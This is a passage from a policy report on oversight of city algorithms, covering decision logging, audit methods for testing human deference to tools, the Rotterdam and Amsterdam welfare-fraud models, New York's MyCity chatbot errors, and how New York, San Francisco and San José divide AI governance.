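New York's general records laws mostly protect records that already exist. Under the City Charter, an agency may not destroy any record without approval from the records commissioner, the city's chief lawyer and the head of the agency, according to the City of New York's *Quick Reference Guide*. How long an agency must keep a record depends on the record's series, so the agency would have to assign its decision logs to a series before it could know when to delete them.

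The state's Freedom of Information Law gives the public a right to see agency records. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Officers Law Section 86* defines these as information kept "by, with or for an agency", which should include a log that a supplier keeps on the city's behalf. But an agency does not have to create a record to answer a request, as the Erie County Clerk's Office explains in its guidance. If a resident asks how long an inspector spent on her case and the agency never recorded the time, it can give her nothing without breaking any rule.

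Agencies may also withhold trade secrets and many internal documents. But according to PEER's *New York Public Record Laws*, they cannot use the exemption for internal material to withhold statistical or factual tabulations or final determinations. Someone studying overrides could therefore probably obtain a count of how often inspectors rejected the software's output, though an inspector's private doubts about a case might stay secret.

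The simplest way to fill the gap would be a rule requiring logging. The Office of Algorithmic Accountability could put one in its standards under Local Law 193 once the office exists.

### Four objections

A decision log can threaten privacy by becoming a second copy of everything sensitive in a case. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes instead of the raw inputs and outputs. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing the file changes the code. For example, an auditor can compare hashes to confirm that a recording in the case file is the one an inspector reviewed, without the log containing the recording.

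Hashing protects short entries poorly. There are about 176 million possible license plates with three letters followed by four digits (26³ × 10⁴), and an ordinary computer could hash them all to find a match. For such fields, the log should point to the case file, which already has access controls. The agency must also keep the original recording for as long as it keeps the log, since nobody can rebuild a recording from its hash.

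Logging is less of a burden for simple tools than for agents. According to the draft international standard, logging adds expense and can slow a system down. But software can fill in most of the ten fields, leaving the inspector to enter a reason. If that took 20 seconds for each of the 15,994 noise events, it would add about 89 hours a year, or 11 for each of the program's eight inspectors. An agent that takes 20 steps per case would produce 20,000 entries for 1,000 cases, and the links between entries take the most resources to store and search. An agency could keep full detail only for the steps that change something for a resident, and it does not need a decision log for meeting captions.

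Suppliers may object that a log reveals how their product works. Their argument is stronger if the log includes thousands of detailed scores along with the inputs, because a rival could use these to train a model that imitates the product. The city can deal with that by limiting who sees the full log. The noise camera's row would not help a competitor much, because it contains a version number, a sound category and a plate. The city has more reason to worry about its own access, because Intelligent Instruments, which supplies the noise cameras, analyses the recordings on its own software platform. The contract therefore needs to say that the city gets the outputs and version numbers.

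Staff have good grounds to object too. If one inspector takes 50 seconds and another takes 25, a manager may start asking the first to speed up, and a safeguard would then encourage careless reviews. Inspectors who know that short times look bad could also leave cases open on the screen. The agency can reduce both problems by publishing times by unit, replacing names with codes and barring managers from using the times as targets. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. But the log can't be completely anonymous, because an investigator who finds a wrongful decision must be able to question the person who made it.

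### Who can see the logs

New York publishes totals from its noise cameras but keeps the evidence from individual cases private. Local Law 7 bars the public from seeing the images, with exceptions for the vehicle's owner and some criminal cases. The yearly report goes to the mayor and the council's speaker and appears on the department's website, but the law gives OTI no special access to the cases behind it. It is unclear whether any other city publishes case-by-case logs or opens them to its technology office.

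Each agency could send OTI one line per case, without names or images, recording the tool version, whether the reviewer overrode the output, the time spent and the result of any appeal. OTI could then see if an agency's override rate fell from 10 percent to 1 percent after a software update, and ask whether the update had improved the tool or a new screen had made it easier to approve the output than to override it.

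The agencies would first have to agree on what their entries mean. Wang and colleagues warn that putting records into the same format does not give them the same meaning. An inspector who marks a noise case "approved" has agreed to a summons, while a scientist at the health laboratory might use the word for a sequencing run that finished without errors. If OTI counted these entries together, the resulting override rate would not be accurate for either agency.

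## How an outside auditor can test who decided

An agency writes its own decision log, and an entry such as "approved" shows only that somebody pressed a button. An outside auditor can learn more by testing how employees handle cases when the tool's output is missing or wrong. Audits of city AI rarely include such tests, because most auditors are investigating a different question.

### Three kinds of audit

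| Kind of audit | What the auditor tries to find out | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Whether the city has rules for its AI and people responsible for them | Policies, inventories, interviews |
| Model | Whether the tool is accurate and treats groups fairly | The software, its training data, past results |
| Decision process | Whether the tool or the person settled the case | Individual cases, with and without the tool's output |

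Cities usually get governance audits, such as the state audits of New York and a recent one in the Dutch city of Utrecht. Utrecht's audit office found that the city had rules for using algorithms responsibly but that staff did not always follow them, so it was not always clear whether the city had done enough to reduce the risks (Rekenkamer Utrecht, *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'*, 2025).

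Even perfect compliance would not show who decides. Suppose a benefits office requires an employee to approve every refusal that its software proposes. The auditor finds the written rule, the training records and a signature on every refusal, and concludes that the office complied fully. The employee may still have signed each refusal after four seconds. Documents can establish only that a person was present at the decision.

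Auditing a model also doesn't show who decided, because employees can follow or ignore a model regardless of its quality. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the national government, drew up a list of basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) describes how the court then used a risk analysis to pick nine algorithms from nine organisations and assessed them against the list. Six failed. Even if an algorithm passed, an auditor would still have to watch what civil servants did with it to find out who decided.

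### Deciding old cases again

The most direct test is to have someone decide a sample of old cases without the tool. The agency doesn't have to change how it works, as it would in an experiment that hid the tool's output from staff in a random half of new cases.

1. The auditor draws a random sample of decided cases from the agency's full list.
2. Someone removes the tool's output, the original decision and anything that gives either away, such as a note saying "high score, refer".
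3. Experienced reviewers who have never seen the cases decide them on the evidence that was available at the time.
4. The auditor compares how often the original staff and the new reviewers agreed with the tool.

Suppose a water department uses a program to recommend who should get a hardship discount, and an auditor samples 300 decisions. The staff's decisions matched the program's recommendations in 282 cases, or 94 percent. New reviewers decided the same cases without seeing the recommendations, and their decisions matched in 240, or 80 percent. The program therefore seems to have changed about 42 of the staff's decisions, or 14 percent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

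A mismatch in a single file proves very little, because two careful people often disagree about a close case. The new reviewers may also be stricter or more generous than the original staff. The auditor can check for this by giving the reviewers a second random sample with the recommendations left in. If they agree with the program 93 percent of the time in that sample, the difference in agreement came from the recommendations rather than the choice of reviewers.

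The test works badly when the original employee knew something that wasn't recorded in the file. An adviser who has talked to a job seeker for half an hour has good reasons to depart from a score, and a reviewer who has only the paperwork can't reconstruct them.

### Planting errors in the queue

An auditor can also plant mistakes to see whether staff catch them. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images they check.

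The reviewers who check whether software has correctly marked Medicaid treatments as related to a person's injury would be a good group to test. The auditor could put a made-up file in the queue in which the software has marked a flu vaccination as treatment for a car accident, and see whether the reviewer corrects it. The planted files need to look ordinary, and a supervisor has to intercept them before the department sends anybody a bill. The auditor should also plant files in which the software is right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect result.

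If the auditor plants only easy errors, the department will look better at catching errors than it is. A flu vaccination is easy to catch, but a back injury that began before the accident and got worse after it is hard. Ideally, the planted errors should match the mix of errors the software really makes, which the auditor has to learn from a model audit first.

Staff may reasonably resent being tricked. The agency can warn them that some files will be tests without saying which, but this will probably make them more careful during the test. The result will then be closer to their best performance than to their usual one.

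### How many cases are enough

If reviewers catch every planted error, the true rate of missed errors could still be above zero, and how far above depends on the number of cases. Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of randomly chosen cases. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean sample 5 percent of the time:

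(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn is about 3, which gives a rule simple enough to use in a meeting:

p ≈ 3 / n

| Cases with no failures | True failure rate is below about (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an auditor checks 300 cases and finds no failures, the result supports a claim that fewer than 1 percent fail. One failure among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6 percent. The auditor would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further failures, to get back under 1 percent.

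New York issued 1,691 noise-camera summonses in 2025. If an auditor drew 300 of them at random and found that an inspector had approved every one before it was issued, at most about 17 of the year's summonses could have been issued without approval. That would be strong evidence that inspectors approve the summonses, but not that they listen to the recordings. To test that, the auditor would have to count something else as a failure, such as a review shorter than the recording.

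The rule assumes that the cases are random and independent. An agency that picks the 300 files itself can pick good ones, and if all 300 come from one conscientious inspector, the result applies only to that inspector. An auditor who plants errors might also have to use fewer cases, because staff who handle 3,000 files a year would soon notice 300 fakes. Using 60 would support only a claim of under 5 percent.

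### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Many tools use a threshold to turn a score into a label. People who score just above it are almost the same as those who score just below, so a large difference in what happens to them probably comes from the label. In a hypothetical example, a program labels an application "investigate" at 60 points or more, and an employee makes the decision.

| Score | Applications | Share the employee sent for investigation |
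|---|---|---|
| 56 to 57 | 200 | 22% |
| 58 to 59 | 200 | 24% |
| 60 to 61 | 200 | 81% |
| 62 to 63 | 200 | 83% |

The share jumps by 57 points at the threshold. If employees were judging the applications for themselves, it would rise gradually through the table, so the label seems to have determined the outcome for more than half of the applicants near the threshold.

The auditor needs the score for every case, including those the tool didn't flag, and has to check three things. The first is that employees see only the label, because a visible score can influence them gradually and leave no jump in their decisions at the cutoff. The second is that nothing else changes at the cutoff, such as which office handles the file. The third is that employees can't move a score across the cutoff. If an unusual number of applicants score exactly 60, somebody may have re-entered applicants' answers to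 get a different label, which would mean that person was deciding, not the tool.

The method gives no information about applicants far from the threshold. Staff might follow the label blindly at 61 points and still overrule it for an applicant at 95 who is obviously telling the truth.

### Comparing before and after

When an agency introduces or withdraws a tool, an auditor can check whether the agency's decisions change. This is partly how researchers learned that hotline workers in Allegheny County paid attention to their new risk score. The main difficulty is that other things change at the same time, so the auditor should look for a comparison office that did not get the tool.

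Suppose the refusal rate at a city's north office rises from 20 to 32 percent after it gets a new program. Over the same months, the rate at the south office, which doesn't have the program, rises from 21 to 25 percent, perhaps because the rules became stricter. If the north office's rate would also have risen by 4 percentage points without the program, the program's effect is about 8 percentage points (12 − 4).

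The effects of withdrawing a tool are harder to interpret. If decisions stay the same, the tool may never have influenced them, or staff may have learned its patterns and kept applying them. If decisions change, the cause may be workload. After the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more to do by hand and got fewer warnings of possible misuse, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). A fall in refusals after such a change could mean that staff had been deferring to the algorithm, or only that they had less time to look for misuse.

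### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam has been closely scrutinized, including through a trial with a proper control group, but it is still unclear how far its welfare model influenced investigators. About 30,000 people in the city receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by the risk that they were breaking the rules. Officials chose about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list for investigation. Some had to show bank statements, and others had investigators count the toothbrushes in their homes to find out who lived there.

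#### The city's own trial

Rotterdam tested the first version in 2017 and described the trial in *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018). The project team drew two random groups, one from the thousand people with the highest scores and one from everyone on welfare. It mixed the groups and gave them to the usual investigators without telling them who belonged to which.

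| | High scores | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 151 | 101 |
| City ended the benefit or reclaimed money | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| City ended the benefit | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| City reclaimed money | 23.8% | 24.8% |

The team concluded that the model worked. The evidence is fairly good for ended benefits, where a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, but much weaker for the overall result, where the figure is 13 percent. The team had asked for at least 300 investigations and got about 250 because the city was short of staff. Even 300 would have been too few, since the city would have needed about 380 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of confirming an overall difference of that size.

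Mixing the two groups is the best feature of the trial, because an investigator who knows that a computer has flagged someone may search harder and find more, which makes the computer look accurate. But the mixing probably didn't fully hide who had been flagged. Everyone in the high-scoring group had been investigated before, compared with 31 percent of the random group, so an investigator who could see that history in the file might have guessed which group many of the people came from.

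The trial's records also show how officials edited the model's list. The team gave welfare officials 700 names from the two groups, and the officials removed 242 of them before choosing whom to investigate. Of those 242, 85 no longer received welfare, 85 had had their payments suspended and 31 had recently been investigated. That leaves 41 names, or 6 percent of the 700, that officials could have removed because they disagreed with the choice. Officials therefore seem to have mostly corrected out-of-date records.

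#### The audit office

Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the city's algorithms in 2021. Dutch law entitles such an office to any document held by the city government that the office considers necessary for its work. *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") reported that the city had no complete overview of its algorithms and nobody with final responsibility for them. The city also did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods. The 2017 trial had been a start, but the city retrained the model every year and changed many of its variables.

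The auditors found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices about the welfare model. They warned that variables such as low literacy could stand in for other characteristics and bias the results. They also found that residents invited to an investigation could not see clearly what part the algorithm had played in the invitation. This finding about missing evidence is the closest the audit came to the question of who decided. The auditors did not compare investigators' decisions with and without the model.

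The city accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations. In a plan dated 26 July 2021, Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) proposed to hire an algorithm expert, set up an advisory board and standardise its impact assessments. The city also suspended the model that year. The audit office later wrote a second report at the city council's request, and it was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*.

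#### The journalists

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED got much more access to the model. After nearly two years of requests and negotiation, the city gave them the model, the code used to build it and a list of its 315 variables. It refused to hand over the training data but accidentally included it in a web file of charts. The records, which had no names, covered 12,707 people the city had investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of WIRED's article.

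With a working copy of the model, the reporters could run experiments that residents could not. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Because nothing else differed, any gap in the scores came from gender. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth, which the city treated as high risk. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to do so as people with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

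The model was not very accurate either. By the city's own evaluation, it was 50 percent better than picking people at random. Random checks found some kind of violation, often an honest mistake, in about 21 percent of recipients, so a list 50 percent better would still be wrong about two people in three.

All of this is an unusually good model audit. The reporters could show what raised a person's rank, and the city's procedure linked rank to investigation, so the model clearly had a large part in deciding whom the city investigated by this route. (The city also used random samples and themed checks.) What happened next is much less clear, because the city refused the reporters' request for the outcomes of the investigations. The reporters therefore couldn't tell whether the flagged groups broke the rules more often, let alone whether investigators were harder on people from the model's list.

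Rotterdam accepted the findings about bias, which matched its own tests, and said it was working on a replacement. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), which gives advice on this kind of profiling, recommended combining it with random samples. Random cases show a city what its model misses, and an auditor can mix them into the queue.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

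Amsterdam knew about Rotterdam's troubles and tried to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and labelled those above 0.56 "worthy of investigation". It used 15 pieces of information, none of them gender, nationality or age, and a type of algorithm that lets staff see what contributed to a score.

On paper, people stayed firmly in charge. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a clumsy machine translation of the Dutch title, describes three of them:

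1. An enforcement employee checks whether a labelled application really needs investigation.
2. If it does, another enforcement employee investigates and gives an opinion.
3. An employee of the income department grants or refuses the benefit.

Staff could also send an unlabelled application for investigation. The city wrote work instructions to prevent automation bias and trained employees to use the model. These safeguards are thorough, but the entry doesn't give the rate at which the first employee disagreed with labels, which an auditor would need to test whether the safeguards worked.

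#### What the reporters could see

MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of Smart Check in June 2025. The city gave them its documents, its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back totals for groups such as women, parents and Dutch citizens.

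This arrangement could suit many cities, since an auditor can learn about real outcomes without seeing anyone's file. But the auditor has to trust the city, as Lighthouse Reports acknowledged, because the city could have returned invented numbers. The reporters saw no sign that it had, but the city couldn't reproduce some of its own earlier results. Totals by group are also too coarse for some tests. For example, an auditor who wanted to compare applications just above and just below 0.56 would need the results broken down by score.

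#### The dry run and the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Human experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women.

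The data scientists then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of the difference between nationalities went away. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months. The bias reversed, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The model also sent more people for investigation than intended and was no better than caseworkers at identifying those who should be investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints MIT Technology Review's article.

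The last point conflicts with the account on the city's research site. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons, but the published figures aren't enough to determine which is right.

#### Who decided in the pilot?

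The sources also disagree about the most important fact here. MIT Technology Review's article says a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening, which made a comparison with the old process impossible. The register entry fits Lighthouse Reports' account better, since it describes an employee checking applications after the model has labelled them.

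If people screened the same applications without seeing the model's label, the city could run a good test by finding the cases in which the screener's assessment differed from the label and counting how often the final decision matched each. If no one screened them separately, the label was the only initial assessment, and the enforcement employee always started from it.

The second arrangement also casts some doubt on the accuracy figures. A flag counted as wrong only if somebody decided that the application did not need investigation. If that person knew the model had flagged it and tended to defer to the model, some wrong flags would have counted as right, making the model look more accurate than it was. The dry run may have had the same flaw, because experts who re-examine only flagged applications know that the model flagged each one. Rotterdam's mixed queue was better in this respect.

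The city could still learn something from its records. If 80 of the pilot applications scored just above 0.56 and 80 just below, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 15 percentage points. The city could then detect whether staff nearly always followed the label, but not whether they deferred to it mildly.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

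### A test for New York

Neither Dutch city has published a test of whether a label changed its staff's decisions, and no city appears to have published one in 2026. The two official reports on New York that year, the state comptroller's follow-up and the Department of Investigation's review of facial recognition, mainly covered rules, training and records.

An auditor could sensibly start with the child-protection model at New York's Administration for Children's Services (ACS). Its reviewers never see a score, but they know that any case sent to them through the model ranked high. ACS could do as Rotterdam did and mix in investigations chosen at random, so that reviewers can't tell which cases ranked high. At about 250 reviews a month, making half of the queue random for two months would take 500 extra reviews if ACS kept every high-ranked case. Without extra reviews, it would have to skip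 250 high-ranked cases, which would be hard to justify. If reviewers found fewer problems in high-ranked cases during the test than before, knowing the ranking had probably influenced them.

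## Whether one central office should govern all city AI

Apart from the mayor, nobody at the centre of New York's government has a clear power to make the Administration for Children's Services run that test. A central office with authority over every agency could order it. The same office could approve tools before agencies use them and halt those that fail. The argument for creating one has four premises:

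1. Few people in a city government can judge an AI system, so they should work in one place.
2. The same risks appear in agency after agency, so one team should learn how to deal with them.
3. Suppliers will offer a single large buyer better terms and fuller information.
4. Residents who think a tool has treated them unfairly need one place to complain.

All four claims are at least partly true, but an office could provide most of these benefits as a service, without power over any agency. The dispute is mainly about whether the office also needs the power to veto agencies' decisions.

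### Scarce experts and local law

An agency that buys one model every few years has little reason to employ someone who can test it for bias, and it may struggle to hire one. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Information & Communications Technology Plan* (2026) says that outdated job classifications and exams exclude qualified candidates and slow the city's hiring. A few specialists in one office could assess many more tools than the same people spread across 50 departments.

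But a specialist in models may not know the law behind a decision. By October 2025, families had sent 140,760 applications for childcare assistance through MyCity, OTI's website for city services, and 46 percent were ineligible. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) recommended automatically checking the child's age and the household's income. OTI objected that state law reserves eligibility decisions for social services agencies, and that the state allows exceptions, such as those for children with special needs and homeless families.

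The auditors replied that a warning would not decide anything and could alert parents to the exceptions. They are probably right, if someone who knows the exceptions writes it. Otherwise, a mother whose disabled son is over the usual age limit might read it and give up on money she could have received.

A city can also lend its experts to agencies and let the agencies keep making the decisions. In July 2026, New York announced five teams of technologists to work alongside agencies (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"*, 2026). But their task is to build digital services, and the first team is making a complaint portal for the city's rules on cancelling subscriptions. Agencies would need a different sort of team to help them test an AI model.

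Cities can also share expertise with each other. San José founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that public agencies could exchange policies and experience. Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer (CIO) and the coalition's board chair, said that a city could adopt a policy "as is" and add its own logo, Piedmont Exedra reported. San José is now turning the coalition into an independent non-profit with a $150,000 grant, according to Macasero in The Mercury News. A small city that copies a policy could have decent rules within a week, but it would still have nobody to carry out the reviews that the rules require.

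### Repeated risks and long queues

Several New York agencies use software that produces captions or transcripts. If one agency finds that its software garbles a particular accent, the others should hear about it, and a central office is well placed to tell them. The office could also test each product once, so that agencies need only assess what is specific to their own use.

However, compulsory reviews can cause delays. San Francisco's technology committee complains in its plan that duplicative reviews add work "without proportionate risk reduction", and it wants purchases of common software to take weeks, not months. Staff who are tired of waiting can bypass the review by using a free chatbot in a browser.

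San Francisco's Department of Technology surveyed employees before the city issued its AI guidelines in 2024, and 75 percent of those surveyed were already using AI in their daily work, according to *The Isle of AI* (Urbach, 2026), an article that Piedmont Exedra republished. This suggests that many employees won't wait for permission, but it doesn't prove that slow approvals drive people to unapproved tools, since the guidelines did not exist yet.

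The length of the queue depends on what the office chooses to review. Suppose it has two reviewers, each of whom works 230 days a year and needs ten days per tool. They can review 46 tools a year. If agencies submit 60, the backlog grows by 14 a year, and after two years a new request waits about seven months. Now suppose that 40 of the 60 are ordinary office programs that need only a one-day check. Reviewing all 60 then takes 240 of the reviewers' 460 days, and there is no backlog. So an office that wants a real veto over risky tools has to let most of the others through quickly.

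A central office can also give staff a better tool than the free chatbot. San Francisco has made Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to about 30,000 employees. In *Responsible Use of AI in City Government*, the city tells them to avoid consumer AI tools that nobody has formally vetted and never to enter city data into them. That instruction is much easier to follow when employees already have an approved tool.

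### One buyer for the whole city

San Francisco's technology plan makes a good case for having departments buy technology together. Departments there often choose it independently, which has left the city with duplicate tools, too many suppliers and systems that are hard to connect. A single buyer also has more leverage to get information from suppliers. A company might refuse to explain its training data to one small department but reconsider if it could lose the whole city's business.

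The city's civil grand jury, a panel of residents that investigates local government, wanted to go further. It recommended letting the CIO and the director of emerging technologies reject departments' purchases. The jury also thought the city was too cautious and should adopt new technology faster, so a central veto can appeal to people who want more AI as well as to those who fear it.

In its reply, the San Francisco Mayor's Office (2025) agreed that divided management hindered technology purchasing but refused to create the proposed veto. It said departments "appropriately make their own procurement decisions" and the existing purchasing process often included a technology and surveillance review. Yet by the end of 2026, the city plans to require the CIO's approval, or an exemption, for every new server. This would let the CIO block a server that a department wants for running a model,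 but not the model itself.

A drawback of central buying is that one bad choice affects every agency. If the central office picks a bad transcription program for 20 agencies, all 20 get poor transcripts, whereas an agency that chose badly for itself would affect only its own. The office will also find it awkward to admit the mistake, especially if it made the product. San Francisco's Department of Technology is testing its own AI model for city use and hopes to extend it across the city in 2027.

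### One place to complain

Residents often can't tell which agency runs a tool, so a single complaints desk would save them a search. Its staff might also notice patterns, such as six people in different boroughs reporting the same wrong translation. But some complaints will concern the central office's own products, as happened in New York with the MyCity Chatbot.

#### The wrong answers

Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, tested the chatbot in early 2024, several months after its launch. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot's answers allowed employers to take a cut of their workers' tips and businesses to refuse cash, and that it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

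Quartz reported that when the reporters asked the chatbot whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, it answered that they did not. With some exceptions, turning such tenants away has been illegal in the city since 2008. A landlord who believed the answer could have illegally denied a family a home.

TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* quotes OTI spokesperson Leslie Brown defending the office's chatbot. Brown pointed out that the site described it as a pilot, warned of risks and told users to check its answers against the links provided. The links were useful, but the warning relied on shop owners to spot legal mistakes when they did not know the law.

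Days after the errors came out, the city had still left the chatbot online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible" and said the city was releasing unproven software without oversight, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Officials later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take.

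#### The argument about the numbers

The City Comptroller published an audit of MyCity on 30 December 2025. The auditors twice asked the chatbot the same question about where a restaurant could put its trash. The first time it said it had no information, and the second time it gave a detailed answer. It answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not one for a "kid 5 year old", and typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors worried that these inconsistencies would be hardest on people with learning disabilities or limited English.

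OTI and the auditors drew opposite conclusions from much the same data.

| Measure | OTI's figure | Auditors' figure | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 | OTI counted only the prompts it had recorded, while the auditors counted all questions asked |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71% | OTI divided by all responses, while the auditors divided by the 70 that users had rated |
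| Acceptable average response time | 30 seconds | 3 seconds | OTI classed the transactions as complex, while the auditors classed opening the chatbot as simple |

The two feedback figures could easily describe the same complaints. Users asked just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 of the 70 ratings they left were negative. That is 71 percent of the ratings and about 2.3 percent of the questions. Neither figure shows how many users were unhappy, because nearly 97 percent of the answers received no rating. The true share could be anywhere from about 2 percent, if every silent user was satisfied, to 99 percent, if none was. The 71 percent figure is probably too high, because people who bother to rate an answer are often the annoyed ones, but OTI's figure is worse because it counts every unrated answer as approval.

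The response times are a clearer example of an office judging its own work. OTI wrote the citywide standard for testing public websites, and its quality-assurance director has to approve the results. When its tests found that the chat feature took more than 24 seconds to load, OTI argued that the more lenient category for complex transactions applied. Opening a chat window does not look like a complex transaction. OTI might still have been right, but nobody outside the office had a say before the product launched.

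OTI rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. One was to test the chatbot systematically for flaws. OTI said it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. Its weekly reports for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers. OTI also said it had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta, so a warning meant for a temporary trial now had no end date.

#### How it ended

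A member of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team saw the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. In January 2026, while presenting a $12 billion budget gap, Mamdani said the chatbot cost about half a million dollars. By 4 February it was no longer available, and a notice on its web page read "beta test has ended".

That was about 22 months after the first reports. OTI owned and ran the chatbot, so it could have switched it off at any point in that time. But OTI had also built the chatbot, and its power to halt it did little good.

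The case is limited evidence against central control. Mayor Eric Adams had promised to make the chatbot the best in the world, and a separate reviewer who answered to him might also have hesitated to shut it down. If the Department of Small Business Services had built the same chatbot, it would have had the same reasons to defend it, and OTI might then have been a useful critic. The lesson is that the people who build a tool should be separate from those who judge it, whether they work in an agency or at OTI.

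### How other cities divide the work

Other cities have divided the work differently. San Francisco concentrates on disclosure and San José on approval.

| | New York | San Francisco | San José |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report a tool | Agencies, once a year | Department heads | Departments and suppliers, when the city buys or builds one |
| Who approves it | The agency | The department, subject to the city's purchasing review | The Digital Privacy Office |
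| Who can stop it | The agency or the mayor, and OTI if it hosts the tool | The department | Staff or the privacy officer, unless the CIO grants an exception |
| What the city publishes | A description and autonomy label for each tool | Answers to 22 questions about each tool | Reviews and suppliers' fact sheets |

#### San Francisco

San Francisco's law began when Hilary Ronen, then a member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, asked which AI programs the city used. She found that no person or department knew, according to Government Technology's *S.F. Bill Calls for Inventory of AI Tools City Uses*. The board passed her bill in December 2024. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024) requires department heads to report each tool's accuracy, any tests for bias, its risks and the level of human oversight. The Controller, who audits the city's departments,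 must check every year that they have complied.

Under the law, suppliers are expected to answer the first 16 of the 22 questions, including the one about human oversight. A supplier can describe how its program lets city employees reject its advice, but it can't know whether they ever do.

Anyone who believes a department has left a tool off the list can write to the CIO. The department has 30 days to correct the omission. If it doesn't, and the CIO considers the complaint valid, he includes it in a quarterly report, and the board has to schedule a hearing within 60 days. A resident could therefore wait about six months for a hearing, and the hearing would cover only whether the tool belongs on the list. The CIO also runs the Department of Technology, so he would decide whether a complaint against his own department was valid.

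The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* (2025) was due to be complete by January 2026. The city described it as preliminary and possibly incomplete, and that description remained after the last recorded change to the data on 26 January. By August 2026, the inventory covered 43 tools from eight departments.

The city has more than 50 departments, but three supplied most of the entries, with 18 from Public Health, 12 from Public Utilities and six from the police. Shum Preston, a former spokesman for California's justice department, pointed out in an opinion article in The Voice of San Francisco that Planning, Building Inspection and the Department of Technology itself had supplied none.

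Some of the departments that reported nothing may have nothing they must report. The law exempts AI that a department uses only for internal administration, such as transcription and graphic design, which probably explains why Copilot is missing. New York lists that kind of software, so its 86 tools and San Francisco's 43 are not comparable. Still, it would be surprising if about 40 departments had no AI that affects the public. Michael Makstman, the CIO, said before the law passed that he had "no gavel to bang on the table", and the law did not really give him the power to compel departments.

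#### San José

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) gives central staff authority over the city's AI. Every AI system needs a review, which the city's digital privacy officer coordinates, and the finance department must ask suppliers whether their products contain AI. Employees who learn that an AI system has caused harm must report it within 24 hours, and those who break the policy can lose their jobs.

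San José's policy also reverses the usual burden when a tool goes wrong by requiring somebody to justify keeping it, rather than to find the authority to stop it as in New York. If staff or the privacy officer determine that a system no longer has a positive outcome, the city must stop using it unless the CIO expressly allows it to continue. When a sudden stop would badly disrupt a service, the CIO has to approve a gradual one.

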